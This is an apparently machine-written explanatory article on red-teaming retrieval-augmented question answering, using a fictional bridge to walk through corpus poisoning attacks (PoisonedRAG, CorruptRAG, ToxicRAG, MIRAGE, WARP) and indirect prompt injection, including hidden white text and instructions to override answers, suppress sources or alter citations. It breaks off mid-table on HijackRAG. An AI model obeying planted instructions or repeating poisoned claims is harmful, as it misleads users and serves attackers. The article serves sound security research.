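# Red-teaming a retrieval-augmented question-answering system: prompt injection, citation stuffing and paraphrase laundering

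## How a retrieval-augmented system answers a question, and where an attacker can write

In retrieval-augmented question answering, or RAG, a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a collection of documents. The collection, or corpus, may be a company's closed database or the open web. A retriever ranks passages by their relevance to the question and passes the top few to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reasons for using RAG: a model's parameters contain nothing written after its training data was fixed, they lack private material, and readers can check an answer that comes with its sources.

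The generator works from whatever the retriever passes on, so anyone who can write to the corpus can try to steer the answer. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) says that for language models this often means probing the model with prompts that might expose a vulnerability. Red-teaming a RAG system also means probing it through its documents.

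In an invented example, a system retrieves five passages for each question and cites a source for every sentence it writes. A user asks when the fictional Ostrel Bridge opened. The correct answer is 1927, and several genuine pages in the corpus give that date. An attacker wants the system to answer 1931 and can plant three documents, each short enough to form a single passage. Using a fictional bridge helps the tester because no model can have learned its opening date in training, so a year in the answer must come from the retrieved text or from a guess.

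### From a corpus to five passages

The system does most of its work before anyone asks about the bridge. It first splits documents into passages, since a whole document would surround the useful sentence with irrelevant text. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) read the documentation of three popular RAG toolkits and worked out a typical architecture, in which a passage runs by default to 1,000 characters and shares 200 with its neighbour, because a cut could otherwise split the answer. *CoverSynth* (2026), a study of how to build test sets for retrieval, uses passages of at most 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) with up to 50 tokens of overlap. Splitting also affects an attacker's chances. If a long planted document names the bridge in one passage and gives the date in another, the system may never retrieve the passage with the date.

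The system then indexes the passages, usually in one or both of two ways. The older way matches keywords, and its standard scoring rule is BM25. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$, *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a formula equivalent to

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,n_t}{n_t+k_1 L},\qquad L=(1-b)+b\,\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of times the term $t$ occurs in the passage. The factor $L$ adjusts for length, where $\ell$ is the length of the passage and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average passage length in the corpus. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the number of passages divided by the number that contain the term. Suppose a corpus has a million passages, of which 10,000 contain "bridge" and ten contain "Ostrel". The weights, in natural logarithms, are then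 about 4.6 and 11.5, so "Ostrel" counts two and a half times as much as "bridge".

The constants $k_1$ and $b$ limit what an attacker can gain by repeating a word. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence of "Ostrel" multiplies the word's weight by 1, three occurrences by 1.57 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. The constant $b$, commonly set to 0.75, corrects for length. At that setting, a single mention has a multiplier of 1.26 in a passage half the average length and 0.71 in one twice the average length. A short planted note about the bridge therefore starts with a modest advantage over a long, genuine history of it.

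Keyword matching fails when a passage uses different words from the question, for instance "the crossing was inaugurated" where the user wrote "bridge" and "open". Embeddings address this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. The retriever treats each list as a vector and compares question and passage by the cosine of the angle between them:

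$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{\vec{q}\cdot\vec{d}}{\|\vec{q}\|\,\|\vec{d}\|}$$

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Many systems scale every vector to length one beforehand, so the score is their dot product. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) does this with vectors of 1,024 numbers. In two dimensions, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while a passage at (1, 0) scores 0.6 against the same question.

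Neither formula has a term for truth. If two passages are identical except that one gives 1927 and the other 1931, their BM25 scores are equal because the question mentions no year, and their embeddings will normally lie close together. The retriever measures whether a passage is about the opening of the Ostrel Bridge, and a false passage can be as relevant as a true one.

Systems that use both indexes have to merge two rankings. *CoverSynth* takes up to 20 candidates from each and applies reciprocal rank fusion, in which a passage at rank $r$ in a list gets $1/(60+r)$ points from that list. A passage ranked fifteenth in both lists scores 0.0267, while one ranked first by keywords but missing from the other list scores only 0.0164. An attacker therefore does better with a passage that ranks passably in both lists than with one tuned to rank first in only one.

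Some systems add a reranking step, in which a slower and more accurate model reorders the candidates. Sample code in *Agentic Large Language Models* fetches 200 candidates, reranks them and keeps eight. The generator receives only the top $k$ candidates. The default $k$ is six in the toolkits that De Stefano and colleagues reviewed, and it is five for the Ostrel Bridge.

### From five passages to a cited answer

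The system now builds a prompt. In the experiments of An and colleagues, a template joins an instruction, the retrieved passages and the question into one input, and the instruction tells the model to use only the documents. De Stefano and colleagues found that this single-prompt design is the default in the toolkit LangChain, which also offers others. In one, the model drafts an answer from the first passage and revises it after reading each later one. In another, it answers from each passage separately and then combines the results. With a single prompt, the model reads a planted passage alongside those that contradict it, so it sees 1927 and 1931 together, whereas with separate answers the conflict appears only at the end. In every design, text from a stranger's web page reaches the model through the same channel as the operator's instructions.

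A model does not always follow an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues asked models questions that Wikipedia can answer, but gave them five random passages instead of relevant ones. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, evidently from what it had learned in training, while Llama-3-8B managed 0.3%. If a tester asked about a real bridge, a correct answer alone would not show whether the model had used the honest passages, because some models would already have known the date.

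Finally, the generator writes the answer and attaches a citation to each claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends that the model decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient, and that the system log its queries and the documents it retrieved. These logs let an investigator trace a wrong answer to its source. A citation tells the reader where a claim came from, but the claim can still be false. For example, the generator could repeat the planted page's false claim that the bridge opened in 1931 and accurately cite that page as the source.

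### What an attacker can reach, and what stays hidden

An attacker can target a retrieval-augmented system without touching the model or the user's prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point central to its review of 135 works. Of the 64 works that mainly present attacks, 42 target the corpus before retrieval, while only four of the 56 that mainly present defences intervene at that stage. These counts suggest that researchers have studied ways to abuse write access to a corpus more than ways to control it, but they do not measure how often real attackers use each route.

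Attackers control every word of their own public web page, but a crawler has to find the page and the page has to rank. A forum comment gives them only a few sentences, but a citation to it will carry the name of the host site, which readers may trust. A wiki edit sits inside an article that may already rank well. Other editors can remove the edit, but an index built in the meantime keeps the false date until the operator refreshes it. An uploaded file can carry the claim into a corpus that has no public pages.

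An attacker can also get text into the system by email. De Stefano and colleagues give the example of Google's assistant Gemini, which can answer questions from a user's mailbox. A stranger emails the user, posing as a contact whose address has changed, and when the user asks for the contact's address, Gemini gives the stranger's. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or who had permission to add it, so the surrounding system has to check.

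*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) treats insert-only access to the corpus as the realistic assumption, meaning the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. Under that assumption, the original pages about the Ostrel Bridge stay in place, and the three planted passages can fill at most three of the five slots. The attacker also has to guess the user's wording, and even a correct guess may not match the query that reaches the index, because some systems rewrite the question before searching.

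Attackers' knowledge of the software varies more. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to a text would raise its rank. This is plausible because many retrievers run on models that anyone can download. In a black-box setting, the attacker lacks the parameters, but researchers differ on what else to allow. Tran and colleagues let the attacker send queries and observe the results. *TriShieldRAG* gives the attacker only the target question and permission to write. Two "black-box" results can therefore assume attackers with quite different abilities, so a reader has to check the whole attack budget: the number of documents, words, queries and attempts the attacker may use, and what the attacker knows about the system.

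Before the system answers 1931, planted text must reach the generator's context, which is called exposure. The answer must then state the attacker's claim or carry out the attacker's instruction, which is called adoption. Exposure does not guarantee adoption. De Stefano and colleagues found that pushing a malicious document up the ranking did not by itself make an attack reliable. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal.

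### Three families of attack and their unsettled names

The simplest attack is knowledge poisoning, which means planting false statements, with no instruction to the model, so that the system repeats them. Much of the literature classes it as corpus poisoning. A standard example in Xu and colleagues' survey is PoisonedRAG, which builds passages that are both easy to retrieve and likely to steer the answer. The three families of attack below either add something to a false statement or change its wording.

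In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model will read as data, so that the model follows them as commands. A planted page about the Ostrel Bridge might contain an instruction to answer "1931", meant for the AI system rather than human visitors. The page need not offer any evidence about the bridge.

Citation stuffing adds references that do not support a claim, to make the claim look better supported. In a source, the attacker might follow "opened in 1931" with references to engineering yearbooks that never mention the bridge, in the hope that the model will favour the page. In an answer, the references appear beside the system's own sentence and can mislead the reader.

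Paraphrase laundering rewords a claim while keeping its meaning. The new wording may get the claim past a filter that would have caught the original. It may also hide a common origin, so that three planted notes about 1931 look like the work of three independent writers.

The terms "citation stuffing" and "paraphrase laundering" have no settled meaning. *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (2024) uses "citation stuffing" for scholars padding their articles with references to make the articles look more valuable. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for software that detects AI-written text, describes paraphrasing a text to get past a detector as laundering, whether or not the text says anything false. Most of the relevant research uses other names, so a search for either phrase will miss it.

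Research on the effect of stuffed citations often uses the term "authority bias". *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a systematic preference for papers because of author prestige, venue and citations, regardless of content. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) studies how the mere presence of a citation, real or invented, changes a model's behaviour. In a related commercial practice, generative engine optimization, publishers edit their pages so that AI search systems will show and cite them more. One such edit is adding references, which an honest publisher may do as readily as an attacker.

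Adversarial claim rewriting, as *AtomEval* (2026) uses the term, means rewording a refuted claim so that it evades automated fact-checking but still asserts the same falsehood. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) studies similar attacks, including paraphrase, on fact-checkers that search the web. In both papers, the attacker rewords the claim being checked without changing the evidence, whereas the attacker in the bridge case supplies evidence for a question the user wrote. Success rates from fact-checking therefore do not carry over directly to planted documents.

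### Testing on a private copy

The tester copies the corpus to a closed machine, adds the three planted documents, builds the index, asks the questions and deletes everything afterwards, so nobody outside the test sees the false date, 1931. If the tester instead edited a real article on the live web and waited for a public system to use it, other people would read the false date, and other sites might copy it before the tester could take it down.

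The copy also makes the test repeatable. The tester can ask the same system the same questions with nothing planted (the clean run), which makes any difference in the answers much easier to trace to the planted text. On a live site, the pages and the search engine's ranking of them may change between runs.

Size is not a major obstacle. An and colleagues ran their experiments on a stored copy of English Wikipedia from June 2024, split into 20,464,398 paragraphs. They used BM25 to choose the top five, which is close to the set-up of the bridge case. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), an entry in a public evaluation of RAG systems, describes a self-hosted index of 921,892,634 passages.

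The test has to cover the whole system, because results for the model alone can be misleading. An et al. found that prompts that broke a model's safety rules when it worked alone failed once retrieval was switched on. Tuning the prompts to the retrieved documents made them more effective, but a tuned prompt can retrieve different documents from the ones it was tuned to.

Testing on a private copy of the corpus skips the attacker's first step, getting text into the corpus, because the tester inserts the documents directly. The test therefore cannot show whether a wiki's editors would have removed the change within the hour, or whether a commercial search engine would ever have indexed the page. The resulting success rate measures how often the attack works once the planted text is in the corpus.

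## Planting a passage that is retrieved and believed

The attacks in this section are all knowledge poisoning. Each has to meet two conditions, exposure and adoption, so its success rate is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(\text{exposure})\times\Pr(\text{adoption}\mid\text{exposure})$$

The equation assumes that the model gives the attacker's answer only after reading planted text. Running the system without planted text tests this assumption. The equation helps in comparing studies, because some papers report the product and others report the factors. If a system retrieves the planted passage for 60% of questions and repeats the false claim in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 48% of questions, but a reader could mistake either of the first two figures for the overall success rate.

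### Building a passage from two parts

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived the two conditions by writing the attack as an optimization problem. The attacker picks $M$ questions $Q_i$ and a wrong answer $R_i$ for each, then adds a set of texts $\Gamma$ to the corpus $\mathcal{D}$ so as to achieve

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\text{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big)$$

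Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of $k$ passages that the retriever returns, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The planted texts enter the formula only through $\mathcal{E}$, so a text can affect the answer only if it ranks in the top $k$ (the retrieval condition).

The generation condition comes from the rest of the formula, which requires the model to produce $R_i$ from whatever the retriever returns. An attacker who cannot read the corpus does not know what the other passages will contain. Zou and colleagues therefore required instead that a model give the wrong answer when the planted text is its only context, which the attacker can test without access to the corpus. They reasoned that such a text would also be more likely to work alongside other passages. This is a rule of thumb, since a passage that works alone may fail when it is retrieved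 with four that contradict it.

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies, the copies filled all five retrieved slots, but the system gave the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions. They solved this by joining two pieces of text, $P=S\oplus I$, where $S$ gets the passage retrieved and $I$ carries the false claim.

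The attacker creates the content part first, by giving a language model the question and the wrong answer and asking for a short text (about 30 words in the experiments) that would lead a reader to conclude the answer is right. If a model reading only that text fails to give the wrong answer, the attacker generates another. GPT-4 needed fewer than three attempts on average. For the Ostrel Bridge, the content part might say that crowds gathered in 1931 to watch the first trams cross the new bridge.

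In the black-box version, the retrieval part is the question itself, so the planted note begins "When did the Ostrel Bridge open?" and continues with the text about the trams. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the same question, then swaps words one at a time to bring the note's embedding closer to the question's. This leaves a partly scrambled string in front of an ordinary sentence, which a human editor would notice at once.

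The extra knowledge helped little. With PaLM 2, a Google model released in 2023, the white-box version succeeded for 97%, 94% and 90% of questions on three benchmarks, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for the black-box version. The black-box notes already filled most of the slots, so there was little room to improve retrieval. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps slightly damaged the meaning of some notes, and that opening a note with the question helps the model connect the false claim to that question.

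### A 97% success rate, and what filled the five slots

The best-known result comes from Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions people typed into Google, with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five texts for each. The system retrieved five passages per question. The black-box attack succeeded for 97 of the 100 questions. Without an attack, the same system answered 70% of the questions correctly.

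The generator receives only five passages from the corpus of 2.68 million, and on average 96% of them were planted. The result therefore shows that a model repeats a false claim when almost all the text it is given agrees on that claim. The size of the corpus matters only if it supplies honest passages that resemble the question more closely than the planted ones do. On the same 100 questions with a Wikipedia corpus of 21,015,324 passages, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

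A separate experiment fixed the number of planted passages among the five and measured how often the black-box attack succeeded:

| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, and the MS-MARCO corpus comes from web pages found through Bing. On all three benchmarks, one planted passage was enough for about half the questions, and two, still a minority, were enough for roughly two thirds or more.

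These figures give a rough forecast for the Ostrel Bridge, where the attacker can plant three notes. If the retriever returns all three, they hold three of the five slots, and the Natural Questions row suggests a success rate of 84%. The retriever may miss some. Suppose it returns each note with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. All three then appear 51.2% of the time, two 38.4%, one 9.6% and none 0.8%, which gives

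$$0.512\times0.84+0.384\times0.76+0.096\times0.48\approx0.77$$

If the probability for each note is only 50%, the success rate falls to 57%. An attacker with a single note would succeed 38% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. Extra notes make it more likely that at least one gets through, and when several do, they support each other by repeating the false date.

Planted passages also push out genuine ones. If they take three of the five slots, at most two passages can give 1927. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because each added planted passage replaced another passage. Zou and colleagues also did not count how many of the remaining passages stated the correct answer. The bridge system could do better than the forecast, since several genuine pages give 1927, or worse, since the model learned nothing in training about a fictional bridge that could counter the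 false date.

### Doing it with one document

Five planted texts per question is a generous allowance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much genuine evidence an attacker has to overcome. They took 50 questions from Natural Questions, retrieved five passages for each from a clean corpus, and had GPT-4o mini judge which passages were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four. Five planted texts would outnumber those passages, and even an attacker with one text may face only one or two passages that give the correct answer.

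CorruptRAG plants one text per question. The text opens with the question, as in PoisonedRAG, then describes the correct answer as an error found in outdated sources and presents the attacker's answer as confirmed by recent data. A planted note on the bridge would say that older histories wrongly give 1927 and that a new review of the records establishes 1931. Every correct passage the model reads alongside it then looks like another case of the old mistake. The attacker has to know the correct answer to write such a note, but can usually get it by asking the system before planting anything.

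CorruptRAG has two versions. The first fills in a fixed template, and the second uses a language model to rewrite the filled-in template as connected prose, so that the false claim can also affect answers to related questions. With the template, the system might answer 1931 when asked for the date and still say, correctly, that the bridge was open in 1929. The rewritten version is meant to change both answers.

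In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the supposed correction as a story. Their planted text acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names institutions that now endorse the new one. For the bridge, the text might say that the 1927 date was long accepted, that an archivist found the 1927 ceremony was for a temporary crossing, and that several historical societies have since adopted 1931. By default, the text is about 220 words long and names up to 15 institutions. The attacker's own model then answers the question from the text alone, and if it does not give the wrong answer, the attacker revises the text up to twice.

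Lu and colleagues held every method to one planted document per question and ran them against four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, success rates were:

- 32% for PoisonedRAG
- 47% for CorruptRAG's template
- 73% for CorruptRAG's rewritten version
- 83% for AuthChain, an earlier attack that combines a chain of invented evidence with an appeal to authority
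- 88% for ToxicRAG

The gap between the first and last figures is large enough to show that a single document's content matters a great deal. The five-point difference between AuthChain and ToxicRAG is about one standard error for samples of 100 questions. Each figure comes from a single run, and the methods may not have been tested on the same questions.

The set-up also makes all five methods look better than they are. The index for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 clean passages, plus the 100 planted documents for the 100 questions, so nearly half of it was planted. In the ToxicRAG run, planted documents took up 47% of the top five results on average, many of which must have been written for other questions. The retriever had few clean passages to return instead. These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether one planted document would surface from a corpus of millions.

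The MS-MARCO results better show what a single planted document can do. That index held 9,139 clean passages, and planted documents made up only 14% of the top five, less than one passage per question on average. At least one appeared for 66% of questions, and ToxicRAG succeeded for 61% to 63%, depending on the model. If it succeeded only when a planted document was retrieved, the models gave the attacker's answer in more than nine out of ten of those cases, so retrieval was the main obstacle.

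A high rank did not ensure that an attack succeeded. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded far more often. A tester who measured only rank would have wrongly judged PoisonedRAG the stronger attack.

### When the attacker has to guess the question

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG all assume that the attacker knows the question, and the first two copy it into the planted text. To test what happens when users word the question differently, Zou and colleagues planted texts for the original questions and then asked paraphrases. On Natural Questions, the share of planted texts among the top five results fell from 96% to 83%, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87%. Changing the system had a larger effect. When an agent wrote its own search queries and could search several times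 before answering, the success rate was 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO.

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for someone who can plant a single document, knows nothing about the system's retriever or model, and never sees the users' questions. The attack starts from a genuine document and works in three stages.

First, a language model lists the document's main claims and drafts a version in which one of them is false. It also writes questions that people might ask about that claim. To vary the questions, it uses six roles, including a novice who wants a definition and an analyst who wants an exact figure. Chen and colleagues took the roles from a 1987 model of how people look for information. The language model writes three questions per role, for a total of 18 per claim.

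In the second stage, the model phrases one question from each role as part of an ordinary sentence in the false document. This serves the same purpose as PoisonedRAG's copied question without leaving a stray question at the top of the page.

The third stage revises the document in repeated rounds. Each round produces six candidates and scores them on two equally weighted measures: how closely the candidate matches the imagined questions according to a substitute retriever, and how often it misleads a substitute model that reads it alongside the genuine document. The second measure is stricter than the generation condition in PoisonedRAG, because the false text has to mislead the model even when the true text is present.

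Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, using GPT-4o mini as the generator and the benchmarks' own questions, which they had not used to create the attack. On BioASQ, about 40,000 biomedical documents, the retriever returned the planted document for 75.7% of questions. The answer repeated the false claim in 78.3% of those cases, so the attack succeeded for about 59% of all questions. The two rates were 99.7% and 95.8% on about 2,100 financial reports, and 100% and 74.8% on about 3,100 news documents.

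The attacker in these tests knows which fact the question concerns, but not its wording, and starts from the document that answers it. A second experiment relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the fact by putting false versions of many claims in one document. On BioASQ, the retriever returned that document for 40.2% of questions, and the answer followed it in 46.8% of those cases, for an overall rate of about 19%. An attacker who wants the system to give a wrong date for the Ostrel Bridge is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who wants to falsify everything on the bridge's page.

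The experiments also show a trade-off between the two conditions, and that an attacker can gain by giving up some retrieval. Before Chen and colleagues added the score for misleading the model, the planted document reached the top five for 80.3% of BioASQ questions, and the answer repeated its claim in 61.4% of those cases. Adding the score lowered the retrieval rate to 75.7% but raised the repetition rate to 78.3%. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success rate, which rose from 49% to 59%.

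Retrieving more passages can dilute the false document, but it also gives that document more chances to appear. On BioASQ, raising $k$ from 5 to 20 cut adoption among exposed cases from 78.3% to 62.8%, while exposure rose from 75.7% to 95.1%. The share of all cases with both exposure and adoption therefore stayed at about 59% to 60%. Dilution does more against an attack that already reaches the top five every time, because exposure cannot rise further.

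Chen and colleagues also tried two documents on GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, using a website they had built to look like a small news service. One page contradicted a Reuters report about injuries in a plane crash and cited official bulletins that did not exist. The model's answer acknowledged the conflict but followed the staged page. The researchers had inserted the page into the search candidates, so they tested only whether the model would adopt its claims, not whether a search would find it. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but they show that a capable model can follow an unknown site over a well-known news agency when the unknown site offers more detail.

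### The open web, where nobody can count on retrieval

On the open web, a new page about the Ostrel Bridge has to rank well in a commercial search engine, which considers much more than a page's similarity to the question. WARP, the attack in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), avoids this problem by adding a short text to a page that search engines already return. In the bridge case, the attacker would comment in a popular forum thread about the city's landmarks instead of publishing three new notes.

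The targets were deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. An attacker cannot predict those searches, so the researchers tested whether their variety protects the agent. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open systems that searched Google through a paid interface and wrote with GPT-4o mini. The topics included restaurants, antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling a cable subscription.

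Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those came from Reddit. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that appeared for two or more questions. One video appeared in OmniThink's results for 11 questions comparing products. Repetition was strongest for topics that people discuss at length online. STORM, for example, returned 48 recurring pages for questions about cancelling a cable service and one for questions about weight-loss supplements.

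The researchers built an emulator that sits between the agent and the search service. When a search returns the chosen page, the emulator adds the attacker's words to the result before the agent reads it. If the search does not return the page, the emulator changes nothing. The agent therefore runs its own searches on the real web, without the researchers posting anything or altering the page itself.

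For each system and topic, the attack used the user-written page that had appeared most often in clean runs. The added text promoted something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin, in about 13 words. These went at the end of the search snippet, the short extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a link. With one page altered per topic, the results were:

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
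|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented entity | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Named it, among runs where the page appeared | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the attacker's text. According to the detailed results, that range belongs to the last row, which shows how often reports named the invented entity in runs where the page had appeared. Over all runs, 22–37% of reports named it. Citation is also a weak sign of success for Co-STORM, which automatically puts every retrieved snippet into its notes, so its citation rate equals its exposure rate.

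Whether the systems named the planted entity depended on the subject. When the page appeared, STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in every report and an invented cryptocurrency in none. The researchers guess that a new roadside service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives, while an unknown coin makes the model more cautious. Longer additions also worked better. In a test on one topic, Co-STORM named the entity in 15% of exposed runs with about 8 added words and in all of them with about 21.

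Two features of the design probably make exposure look easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers chose each page from the agents' search records for the same questions used in the test, whereas an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. The emulator also puts the added words straight into the snippet. On the real web, the search engine selects which part of a page to show, and it may never show a new comment at the bottom of a thread.

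A second experiment removed the snippet problem by giving the agents full Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end. The attacker's text then made up at most 4% of everything the agents retrieved. With three altered pages per topic, reports named the entity in 52.5% of exposed runs for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. These rates are close to the earlier ones despite the small share of planted text. PoisonedRAG's success depended heavily on how many of the five passages were planted, but its question had a correct answer that the other passages could supply. A report on restaurants can name the real ones and still add the invented one, so the attack can succeed without displacing information from honest sources.

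The altered result reached the agent much less often when the questions were more varied. The researchers adapted 460 questions from online discussions of medical supplements and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that does not exist. The altered result reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and the report named the compound in 46.5% of those, or 10% overall. The 46.5% is close to the 50.6% in the main test, so nearly all of the drop in the overall rate came from retrieval.

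There is some evidence that people already try this. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements recognized they were a target and changed their rules. The study does not measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation or how soon a search engine would pick it up.

The obvious defence is to ignore sites where users write the content. Blocking eight such sites in Co-STORM removes them as a route for the attack, though other editable sites remain. It lowered the average quality score, assigned by a language model on a five-point scale, only from 4.30 to 4.26, although according to the abstract, dropping this material makes reports worse. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov argue that such scores miss the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for questions about restaurants or cancelling a contract. But a system asked when a bridge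 opened would lose little by ignoring forum comments.

The commercial systems may differ widely in how exposed they are. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research reports pointed to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. The researchers could see only what these systems cited, and a system can read a page without citing it. The researchers did not attack either system, because the emulator cannot reach searches that run on a company's own servers, and attacking without it would have meant publishing false recommendations where real people would find them.

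## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Indirect prompt injection plants an instruction in a document the model retrieves, whereas knowledge poisoning plants false evidence. For example, a planted note might contain an instruction to answer "1931" when the other pages give 1927. The attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction as if the operator had written it, so the note doesn't have to outweigh the evidence for 1927. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to applications built on language models.

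### Why a model can follow orders in a document

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens. The RAG system joins its own instruction $s$, the retrieved passages $d_1,\dots,d_k$ and the question $q$ end to end, and the model assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$:

$$P(y\mid s\oplus d_1\oplus\dots\oplus d_k\oplus q)$$

The language model receives the instruction and the retrieved documents as one string. With a conventional database, a programmer can send a fixed command with empty slots and supply the user's text separately. The database parses the command before it fills the slots, so nothing in a slot can become a command. A language model has no such step. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems and can't be fixed like an ordinary bug.

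Formatting and training keep instructions and documents apart. Chat models use special tokens to mark where the operator's message, the user's message and a tool's output begin. Developers then train the model on examples in which the right response follows the operator and the user and treats everything else as source material. This gives the model a strong tendency to do the same with new inputs, but does not guarantee that it will. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, says current models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. It says the problem is more serious for agents because their tasks routinely involve web pages and other outside material.

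In the earliest prompt injections, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead place instructions in a web page or an email, which could take control of an assistant when an innocent user asked it to read the text. They demonstrated this on deployed products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Their list of possible uses included producing false summaries and hiding particular sources from the user, both of which apply directly to question answering.

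The same year, the computer scientist Mark Riedl added a line of white text to his web page asking Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel, and Bing did. Human visitors couldn't see the line against the white background, but software that extracts text from a page usually discards colour and font size, so the model received the line along with the rest of the text.

### What an injected order can change

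A system that only answers questions cannot send money or delete files, so an attacker can affect only the answer and its citations. The simplest attack is an instruction that overrides the answer, and the planted note about the Ostrel Bridge contains one: give 1931, whatever the other passages contain. The tester can easily tell whether the attack worked, unless the answer mentions both 1931 and the year in the other passages.

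An order can also promote or suppress a source. The note might contain an order to treat one local history site as the authority on the bridge and disregard the city archive. If that site gives the date as 1931, the note doesn't have to mention a date. Attackers with insert-only access cannot delete the archive's page, but they can try to make the model leave it out of the answer.

The note might instead order the system to refuse, for example by replying that no reliable information about the bridge exists. This attack is easy to miss because a well-designed system sometimes declines to answer for good reasons. When De Stefano and colleagues ran their test system with nothing planted, it gave a non-committal reply to 14.2% of questions. Refusals are therefore evidence of an attack only if they become more common after the tester plants the note.

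Finally, a hidden instruction can change the citation list while leaving the answer correct. The system still answers 1927 but cites the attacker's page, which gains visitors and a reputation for accuracy. A test that checks only the year would miss this. A filter for such instructions could also flag legitimate text, since many scholarly pages contain requests to cite a particular edition.

### Why a plain injection often fails, and what HijackRAG adds

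An order to answer "1931" shares few words with the question "When did the Ostrel Bridge open?", so the retriever may never return it. If it does, the model still has to follow the order instead of answering from the passages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HIJACKRAG*, separated these two obstacles by building a planted text from three parts and then removing parts of it:

$$m=R\oplus H\oplus I$$

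The retrieval text $R$ makes the passage resemble the question. The hijack text $H$ comes next and is meant to turn the model from the user's topic to the instruction $I$, which states what the system should output. Zhang and colleagues adapted their hijack texts from a public competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to defeat language models. They discarded long, irrelevant and near-duplicate entries and turned the rest into templates.

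The black-box and white-box versions build $R$ as PoisonedRAG does, from a plain copy of the question or from one with words swapped. The tests used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages. An attack succeeded if the model printed a fixed test phrase. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, the success rates were:

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
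|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack text and instruction, without the question | 0% | 0% | 0% |
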